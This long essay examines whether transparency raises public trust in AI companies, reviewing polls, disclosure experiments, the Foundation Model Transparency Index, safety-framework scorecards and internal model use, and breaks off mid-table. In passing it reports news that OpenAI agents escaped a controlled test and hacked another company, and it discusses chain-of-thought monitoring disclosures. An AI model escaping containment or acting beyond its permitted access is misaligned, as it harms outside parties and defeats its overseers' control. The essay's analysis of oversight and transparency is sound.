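Even with a perfect question, a poll can show that distrust and opacity coexist but not that one causes the other. If a poll found that people who think a company is hiding something also distrust it, their suspicion might have caused the distrust, or the reverse. Losing a job to automation could also cause both. Separating these possibilities requires an experiment in which researchers give some people more information than others and compare their trust.

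### The same documents, different levels of trust

Polls can compare trust in AI companies across groups. The companies publish the same documents for everybody, so differences in what they publish cannot easily explain why some groups trust them more than others.

In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, although both groups have access to the same system cards. Differences between countries are also large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) combines surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. An older KPMG study of 17 countries, summarised in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), put confidence in the government's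 ability to regulate AI at 86% in China, 60% in Singapore, 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. These surveys measure optimism and confidence in governments rather than trust in OpenAI or Google, and people in different countries may use different companies' products or interpret the word "trust" differently.

In Veleonis's survey, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average margin of 20 points, but viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. Google and OpenAI both scored zero for basic model information in Stanford's transparency index, yet voters viewed Google favourably and OpenAI unfavourably. Anthropic's 190-page system card does not seem to have made the company popular. Voters were probably judging the companies by search engines, phones and social networks they had used for years. When asked which of the eight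 companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters picked none or were unsure, and Google led with 10%.

Secrecy could still be a general cause of distrust. If it lowered trust by a similar amount for every company and in every country, these comparisons would not show it.

### Rival explanations

Polls show widespread fear that AI will eliminate jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac's figure rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025 found 71% concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently" (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21%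 a year earlier.

Job pessimism grew between 2024 and 2026, but the share of people in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI barely moved, from 51% to 52%. It had already risen from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) compares this year's figure with 37% in 2021 and concludes that people trust AI less the more they see of it. The comparison leaves out the three flat years in between, and Pew worded the question differently in 2021. Companies published most of their safety frameworks and made the Seoul commitments during those flat years, and public concern did not visibly fall. But Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and few respondents would have read a safety framework.

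Incidents are another possible explanation, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The Reuters report connects its results to news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, but distrust was widespread long before the incidents of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, in which 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good from AI was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September, so it changed little over a summer of alarming news. The share in Reuters/Ipsos polls who think AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could be chance. Neither question measures distrust of the companies in particular,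 which incidents may have deepened.

The companies' own warnings may have reduced trust in them. Tangermann accuses the industry of "fearmongering", and *AI’s PR is in the toilet*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, argues that voters naturally become uneasy when the people building a technology give odds of catastrophe. Many people had heard the warnings by September 2026, when 69% told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. But 72% of voters in the 2023 poll already wanted to slow AI down, at a time when Altman was arguing against a slowdown. If warnings do reduce trust, then openness does not always increase it, because a frank account of a model's dangers is also a disclosure. It would still be sensible for the public to become more wary after an accurate warning.

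Distrust of AI companies may also reflect a wider loss of trust in institutions. AP-NORC (2026) found, in a study with USAFacts, that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Vox, more specifically, that people learned from a decade of crises caused by technology companies. Her explanation seems more plausible than general distrust, since voters still like Apple and Microsoft.

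Distrust of institutions also makes it harder to find a body the public would trust to check AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither political party to handle AI, and 83% of the voters in Veleonis's survey distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. The public may be more willing to believe scientists. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the top choices to determine the technology's development were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. JUST Capital, which researches public attitudes to business, found no consensus about who should monitor safety. Among people who use AI every day, 23% chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18% chose a coalition of AI companies, and 20% were not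 sure.

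## Experiments on whether disclosure raises trust

An experiment can show more than a poll if it randomly assigns people to read either a company's disclosures or nothing. The two groups should start out with similar views, so any large difference in their trust afterwards probably comes from the reading.

Nobody appears to have used a frontier AI company's real documents to test whether disclosure raises trust. The closest experiments use imaginary AI companies, or concern vaccines, elections, governments or people who admit to using AI at work.

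### Imaginary AI companies

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports the most direct test. In February 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Singapore to grade 40 short descriptions of unnamed companies. Each description covered five things: how much the company explained its technology, whether it saw the technology's benefits for society and listened to customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how well its technology handled complex situations. Each item had three versions, which the researchers combined in different ways. They treated each person's first 13 grades as practice and analysed the remaining 16,200.

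A company with the worst version of all five items got an average grade of about 2.9. The table gives the estimated effect of improving one item.

| Change in the description | Added to the grade |
|---|---|
| Full explanations of how the technology works, instead of none | 1.82 |
| Selective explanations, instead of none | 0.87 |
| Sees the benefits for society and uses customers' feedback, instead of neither | 1.52 |
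| International standards, instead of the company's own | 0.62 |
| National standards, instead of the company's own | 0.47 |
| Copes with a variety of complex situations, instead of only standard ones | 0.14 |

The article does not give the maximum grade, so the figures are most useful for comparing one change with another. Explaining the technology fully raised the grade about three times as much as following international standards did. In a second task, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more, and 63% chose one that explained its technology fully over one that followed international standards. When each company had a fault, participants split almost evenly between one that explained nothing and one that followed only its own standards.

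This is evidence that people like openness in an AI company, but participants only read a sentence stating that the company provided an explanation, and never saw the explanation itself. They may react differently to an actual 190-page system card. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants expected other people to evaluate the technology and tell them whether to trust it. If so, disclosure could reassure people who never read it, but the experiment did not test that suggestion.

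The researchers also treated "no explanations" as the industry norm. Companies that publish system cards are closer to "selective explanations", so the move from selective to full explanations, which added about 0.94, is more relevant to them. The explanations covered how the technology works, and the descriptions did not mention security, monitoring or incidents. The researchers recruited participants through Telegram groups, and the sample was fairly young (average age 32) and well educated.

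One of their findings is weak evidence that partial disclosure can look suspicious. Selective explanations added about 0.2 less to trust when the technology could handle only some complex situations, and the researchers wondered whether readers thought the company was hiding something. But selective explanations still did much better than none, and the article's discussion of such combinations contains errors, including describing an effect as positive when its own table shows it as negative.

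### Admitting to the use of AI

Other experiments have found that disclosure lowers trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested how people respond when someone discloses using AI for a piece of work. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently tended to trust the discloser less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks included communications, data analysis and art, and the disclosers included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

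Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see the conduct as proper and acceptable. The drop occurred under different framings of the disclosure, whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, and even when people already knew about the AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which reviews several similar experiments, notes that people with a positive view of AI reacted less strongly.

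These experiments differ from the case of AI companies because the discloser was usually a person doing a job that others expect a human to do, whereas nobody expects Anthropic to avoid AI. But a company that discloses its internal deployment is partly making the same kind of admission. If it reveals how much it relies on one model to test or train the next, it might lose trust because readers find the practice improper, even if they admire the honesty. In that case, its earlier silence would have protected it from an accurate judgement.

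The two researchers report on the University of Arizona's website that getting found out later erodes trust even more than disclosing does. A company can still expect to lose less trust by staying silent if it thinks exposure is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure lowers trust in a company by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. The expected loss from silence is then 20 points multiplied by the chance of exposure, so a company that puts that chance below 50% expects to lose less by staying silent. Whistleblowers and outside reviewers can change that calculation by making exposure more likely.

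The amount of detail also matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared readers' trust in news articles that carried no note about the use of AI, a one-line note or a detailed note. Only the detailed note lowered trust, as measured by readers' answers and by how many chose to subscribe. Yet about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed notes. People can want information that makes them trust the publisher less, so polls in which nearly everyone wants AI companies to publish their test results do not necessarily mean that publishing them would raise trust.

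Readers also checked the article's sources more often after seeing either note, and most often after the detailed one. This looks like a good result by O'Neill's standard because the disclosure led people to check the article for themselves, though a company that judged its transparency only by whether trust rose would consider the disclosure a failure.

### Bad news and the people who deliver it

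Frank disclosure can affect both trust in a product and trust in whoever describes it. Experiments on vaccines separate these effects better than most research on AI does. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues ran with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. The experiments were pre-registered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis before collecting data. People who read an open account of a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to accept the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

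The experiments tested two of the likely mechanisms and found both. Bad news lowered confidence in the product, and candour raised confidence in the speaker. For an AI company, this would mean that a candid system card might reduce sales of a model while improving the company's reputation. It would also explain why a company might avoid candour even if it improved its reputation, because the company would lose the sales first.

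A British experiment found a smaller benefit. In April 2021, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 UK adults to one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative. One was a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website. The alternative was a balanced style that set out benefits and risks, admitted uncertainty and corrected common misunderstandings in advance. Readers overall did not find the balanced style less trustworthy, and those who began with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine seemed to find it slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Since about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, a balanced message might suit many of the people AI companies most need to convince, though nobody seems to have tested this.

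The vaccine results may not carry over to AI companies. A health authority usually describes the side effects of someone else's product, while an AI company describes flaws in its own. Readers may find the company's candour more impressive because it has more to lose, or they may trust it less because of the flaw. They may also suspect a sales pitch, as critics did when AI executives warned about their own models.

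An experiment on governments gives some support to the pessimistic view. Participants read about the use of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Gains in efficiency initially raised their trust in the institution, but trust fell sharply when the text emphasised structural risks, such as whether citizens could challenge a decision. Because the institution had chosen to take the risk, it is a closer comparison for an AI company than a health authority is. But the experiment varied only how prominent the risks were, and did not test whether trust would have fallen less if the institution had disclosed them itself.

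Research on government transparency gives little support to the idea that openness reliably creates trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran two similar series of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. They expected the effect to depend on culture, including how readily people accept inequalities of power and how much they think about the long term. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, later described the results of that study and several others as mixed, with trust rising in some cases and falling in others.

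Telling people that they have a right to information may not raise their trust. In two survey experiments, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, informed some Americans about their rights under freedom-of-information law. The researchers expected this to increase trust in government agencies, but it made no difference or reduced trust slightly. A safety framework that the public knows about but never reads might have a similarly weak effect, although, unlike a freedom-of-information law, it doesn't let citizens ask for documents.

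These results are hard to reconcile with the large positive effect in Singapore. One possible reason for the difference is that Prissé and colleagues showed participants information about transparency dozens of times, as one of only five facts about a company with no history, whereas people already have opinions about their own government and Google.

### When someone else does the checking

Brundage and colleagues argue that the public increasingly suspects companies of "safety-washing", and that outside audits can directly address this suspicion. A survey experiment with 3,002 people tested part of this claim. Participants rewarded AI firms for having audits, and valued external audits more than internal ones.

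This is the best evidence so far that people give more weight to a third party's word than to an AI company's own. But much of the design was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge profiles whose features the researchers vary at random, and an audit was just one of those features. As in Singapore, the result shows that people like the idea of an audit, but not how they would react to a report with awkward findings.

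Research on elections comes closer to that. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans on post-election audits of vote counts. They varied features such as who conducted the audit and what it found. How the audit was run affected voters' confidence much more than its findings did, as long as it did not uncover exceptionally large errors.

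This could encourage AI companies, because it suggests that a well-run audit can report ordinary faults without destroying confidence. But if people react mainly to who did the audit and how, a respectable procedure could also reassure them about a company whose results were mediocre. The elections in the study were legitimate, so greater confidence in them was justified, whereas greater confidence in an AI company's security might not be.

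The source of bad news seems to matter in finance too. *Maintaining Public Trust* examined how non-professional investors judge restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. Trust was higher when the independent auditor initiated the correction than when a regulator did. Perhaps investors see an auditor's correction as a sign that the normal checks are working, and a regulator's intervention as a sign that they failed. The equivalent for an AI company would be an appointed assessor reporting a flaw before a government agency or a journalist finds it.

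Labels are a much shorter way to communicate an outsider's verdict, but the earlier studies reviewed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) disagree on whether they raise trust. Trust seals on shopping websites increased users' trust in a 2016 study, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. A 2008 study also found none, possibly because participants did not know what the label meant. Research from 2020 suggests that labels help a system that seems fairly untrustworthy but add nothing once it seems trustworthy enough. Most AI companies start from a low level of trust, so if this is right, they have more to gain from a label than a company that people already trust.

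Signalling theory is the usual explanation for why a label should work. The developer knows more about the system than the user does, and the label passes on some of that knowledge. Users learn very little from a label that anyone can award themselves. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted "something centralized" so that companies could not invent their own labels. Other remarks raised the worry that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Without random assignment, the interviews can suggest why a label might fail but cannot measure its effect.

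### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gives people the same facts about an AI company from different sources and then measures their trust in the company. An experiment that did so could take one security claim, for example that only a small number of staff can copy the model weights, and present it to randomly chosen groups in three forms:

- a statement by the company
- an independent audit with some passages redacted
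- the same audit in full

A fourth group would read nothing about security, to show whether even the company's own statement is better than silence.

If the full audit contains more information than the redacted one, readers may trust it more because of what it reveals, and researchers could not separate this effect from readers' dislike of redactions. The first version of the experiment should therefore keep all the important facts visible in every form of the report. The redacted report would show blacked-out passages with a note that the company had removed them, while the full report would have only routine technical details in those places. A later version of the experiment could redact important facts.

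Each form should also come in a reassuring version, in which the access controls work, and a troubling one, in which a former contractor's account could still copy the weights. The six combinations would let researchers see whether people trust the company more when it deserves it. A useful form of disclosure would leave trust much higher in the reassuring version than in the troubling one. If the full audit raised trust by the same amount in both, it would be good public relations for the company but of little use to readers.

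The questions should measure different kinds of trust separately. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an experiment on AI disclaimers, asked participants to rate, on separate scales from 1 to 5, how much they trusted a paragraph and how likely it was to be correct. In the proposed experiment, participants would rate how likely the security claim is to be true, how competent the company is, and how honest it is. Researchers should also observe behaviour, such as whether participants open the full report or choose a rival's product when offered both. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which told non-experts about a model's limitations, found that people's general readiness to trust predicted their trust in the system, while their knowledge of AI did not, so researchers would need to ask about this readiness before showing participants anything.

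The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally small, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

so six groups need about 2,350 people, and the group that reads nothing brings the total to roughly 2,750. To find out whether bad news does less damage when it comes from an auditor, the researchers must compare two differences, which doubles the number per group. The six groups would then need about 4,700 people. This is affordable, since the vaccine research used far more.

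Half the participants could read about a real company and half about an invented one, to show how much an existing reputation weakens the effect. In a follow-up a few weeks later, researchers could tell some of them that the claim had turned out to be false. The results from Arizona suggest that exposure would hurt a company that had kept quiet more than one that had admitted the problem, but they don't show how trust in a company or its auditor changes after an audit has confirmed a false claim.

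If secrecy is an important cause of distrust, the full audit should raise trust the most, and the company's statement should at least raise it more than silence does. The redacted audit's effect is harder to predict. The company's statement also leaves things out, but no black bars mark the gaps, and people in the laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin often failed to suspect omissions they could not see. Readers might therefore trust the company's statement more than a redacted audit, even though the audit gives them better evidence. If they do, a company that knew this would have a reason to avoid audits, or to keep any audit it commissioned private.

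## Scored comparisons of what companies publish

Studying whether openness affects trust requires a measure of how open companies are. The most thorough so far is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities published in editions dated October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. Other researchers have scored companies' safety frameworks and their promises to governments.

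### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, called indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. The 30 model indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what rules they must follow and how the company handles incidents.

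The team asked 23 companies to each write a report on its flagship model that addressed every indicator. Seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. They searched public documents by hand and had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information the agent had missed on eight. The researchers checked the agent's findings before using them because some were irrelevant.

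Two team members then scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. They sent each company its provisional scores and invited it to reply. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators each. The average score rose by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Because emails and meetings can change a score this much, the index partly measures how much effort a company's staff put into it, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

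They also disclose that one of the lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. They write that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### What earns a point

Indicator 1 covers how a company acquires its training data. The scoring notes list six methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, paying people to create or label data, and generating data with a model. They also include a category for anything else. To earn the point, a company has to make clear which of these it uses, which the example answer does in two sentences.

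Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for its answer about o3's training data. OpenAI wrote that the data included public information from the internet, information from partnerships, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". A reader cannot tell from this whether OpenAI downloaded existing datasets or whether any of the data came from another model.

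Anthropic earned the point on indicator 1 for Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as listing public web pages collected by its own crawler, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, chats from users who opted in, and data "generated internally". This answer is only slightly clearer than OpenAI's. The scorers assumed that a model had generated the internal data, though Anthropic did not say so. OpenAI described its crawler two questions later and got a point for it there. Different scorers might reasonably have given the two companies the same mark on indicator 1.

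Both companies scored zero in the index for outside testing before release. They named their testers, who included American and British government institutes, but did not disclose the terms, such as who controlled publication of the results and whether anyone was paid. Readers need these facts to judge how independent a tester was, and a long list of respected names can distract them from the omission.

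### Results

The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100. The table shows who wrote each company's report and, for companies in both editions, how the score changed from 2024.

| Company and model | Who wrote the report | Score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
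| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Researchers | 32 | New |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Researchers | 14 | New |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 | New |

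(Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 produce their published average.)

The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they have more reason to ask about its training data. IBM also gives outsiders access to the data. But IBM's model is far from the frontier. The company puts the total cost of Granite 3 8B at about $10 million, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list, but Google or OpenAI would probably reveal more to competitors by doing the same.

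Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, because companies under similar pressures behave so differently. This explanation seems right for the gap in scores between Anthropic and xAI, which both compete at the frontier, but it is less convincing for the gap between IBM and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Its five members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and on only two of the other 15 did OpenAI earn a point that Anthropic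 missed.

Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, usage and impact. On average they earned 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for impact, which covers matters such as which businesses and governments use a model. But they earned 69% for acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do.

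Companies seem more willing to publish information that helps them. All thirteen published terms of use, which can help a company in court. Twelve published results from tests of what their models can do, which are useful for marketing. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, even though a model trained on the test questions will get an inflated score.

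The lack of disclosure about usage and impact may matter most to the public. In polls, people say they worry about jobs and AI's effects on society, but companies publish little that would help anyone assess those effects. Anthropic is a partial exception because it has published an analysis of one million conversations and a study of the economic tasks people use Claude for. But no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

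Some companies now say openly that they are withholding information. Anthropic's report repeats the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information is proprietary and secrecy protects its competitive advantage. Amazon acknowledges that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google does so for 30. Google sometimes gives a more specific reason, such as that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. These admissions make the gaps visible, but Anthropic's repeated explanation explains little about why any particular detail is missing.

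### Why the average fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Transparency probably did decline, but the 17-point drop overstates how much.

The two editions cover different sets of companies. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 or 6 points, to about 49 in 2025. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average to 41. Adding these four companies, which disclose very little, therefore accounts for roughly half of the headline fall.

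The questions also changed, as the team kept only nine indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many became harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and could earn some points by explaining that another firm, such as a cloud provider, held the information. The new questions could easily explain small falls like those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but are less likely to explain all of Meta's 29-point fall, especially as IBM and Writer improved under the same rules.

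Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to write reports in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile those for Anthropic and Mistral. Company-written reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because companies can include previously unpublished information.

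The companies that wrote no report may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on inherently public information, which the researchers should not have missed, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from cases where a company stopped giving information it used to give:

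- In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and also gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how it detects and bans users who break its rules. The card for o3 has much less on enforcement.
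- Meta listed the kinds of harmful request it had considered for Llama 2, but published no similar list for Llama 4.
- Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

These examples cannot show how common such losses are, because Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Some of the losses are also minor. For example, a reader who knows the type of chip and the total hours can still estimate the computing power Meta used. Mistral lost points partly because it changed what it sells. Its model in the 2024 edition had open weights, which anyone could download, but its 2025 flagship did not.

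*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) nevertheless cites the 17-point figure as evidence that companies have not improved over time, although the average was about 4 points higher in 2025 than in 2023.

No 2026 edition of the index appears to have come out by November 2026. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper published in October, used the December 2025 versions of 24 indicators to assess what developers disclose about pretraining. Every model in the 2025 edition now has a successor, so the scores show what companies disclosed that year. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because European law now requires a public summary of that data and they had matched their questions to the official form for it.

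### Late and missing documents

Even a thorough document can arrive too late to be useful. Google was late in publishing both the technical report and the model card for Gemini 2.5. According to Stanford HAI, British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4.

The index deducts few points for late publication. Only two of its 100 indicators require a company to publish the results of its tests, one for abilities and one for risks, when it releases a model. A company that published a full system card three months after release would lose at most those two points, even if millions of people had used the model in the meantime.

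*Silent Updates* (2026) scores companies on what they disclose after release, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary customer access. It treats a low score as a sign that outsiders could find no verifiable disclosure, not as evidence of misconduct. Low scores on the transparency index are best read the same way. xAI's 14 shows that it gave the public very little evidence that it tests its models well, which does not mean its testing is poor.

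### Different questions, different rankings

A company's score also depends on which model the researchers choose and what they ask about it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 38. Models from Google, Meta and OpenAI each scored 31, or about 74%, far better than those companies did on the transparency index.

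The two results are compatible because they cover different kinds of models. The high-scoring models from the American companies were ones whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while the transparency index scored OpenAI and Google on flagship models whose weights they don't release. A company can document a small open model well and disclose little about the model that brings in most of its revenue. The flagship matters more for public trust because more people use it and it is likely to be more capable.

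Narrower scorecards can capture details that a 100-point index misses. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how well they can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The audit uses five indicators and scores from 1 to 5. It identifies OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first from any developer to report, in a standard release, how much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring.

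The method is less rigorous than that of the transparency index. Its scoring guide defines only scores of 1 and 5, so the two authors relied on their own judgement to assign the scores in between. They consulted outside researchers but did not have several people score independently. They recommend that someone with deeper access repeat the exercise, such as an outside assessor who works inside the company (an "embedded evaluator").

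### Scoring promises

The transparency index applies the same standard to every company, whether or not the company agreed to it. Another approach is to look for evidence that companies did what they promised.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published about their commitments to the White House, which sixteen companies had made by then. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights. According to Wan and colleagues' summary, eleven of the sixteen had published nothing by the end of 2024 to show that they were keeping this commitment.

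The 2025 index found more disclosure, with eight of its thirteen companies describing some of the measures they take against theft. The two studies cover different companies, so their results are not directly comparable, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies disclosed their measures because they were asked to for the index. They also think that this level of detail does little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough about these measures to score the point.

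Readers can learn very little from that point about whether the weights are safe. Under the scoring notes, a company earns it by naming specific steps it takes to protect the weights, or by admitting that it takes none. This is a sensible rule for an index of disclosure, since the admission would be very informative. But a company with excellent security, one with no security and one that lied about its security could all get the same mark.

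For nearly every indicator, the scorers check whether a company's statement answers the question, but they usually cannot check whether it is true. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic the theft-prevention point after reading the company's published report on its protections, which describes measures such as two-party control, where one employee cannot act alone. The scorers did not test those measures. Outsiders can verify a few indicators, such as whether a company has released a model's weights, by trying to download them. But for most claims about training, internal security and monitoring, the evidence stays inside the company, so the public would have to take its word even if it scored 100.

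*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect a standard that no company yet meets. The evaluation covers only written plans, and a company may do more or less than its plan says.

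### A promise that changed

A score for a promise also goes out of date when the company changes the promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

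Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy replaces the old pledge and relies more on publication, including risk reports and a "roadmap" of planned safety work.

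The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does not stop its rivals from building the same thing. But every leading company can make the same argument, and a pledge that lapses when rivals are close offers the least protection when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety. Anthropic could reply that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one it would probably break.

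The rewrite also shows how scorecards can rate the same decision differently. A scorecard that counts published information would probably raise Anthropic's score for the new reports and roadmap, while one that grades the strength of commitments would lower it for the missing pledge. Because the policy was public, outsiders could compare the old and new versions and argue about the change, but they could not make Anthropic keep the old one.

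## What companies report about monitoring and internal use

A developer can use a model for a lot of important work before publishing its system card. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour window for alignment tests. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues take both examples from the companies' documents.

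Scorecards can record whether a company has described such work, but only the company can observe most of it.

### What outsiders would need to know

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer about their internal models. The table summarizes the questions, the reasons for asking them, and the drawbacks they acknowledge.

| Category | What the developer should disclose | Why outsiders need it | Admitted costs |
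|---|---|---|---|
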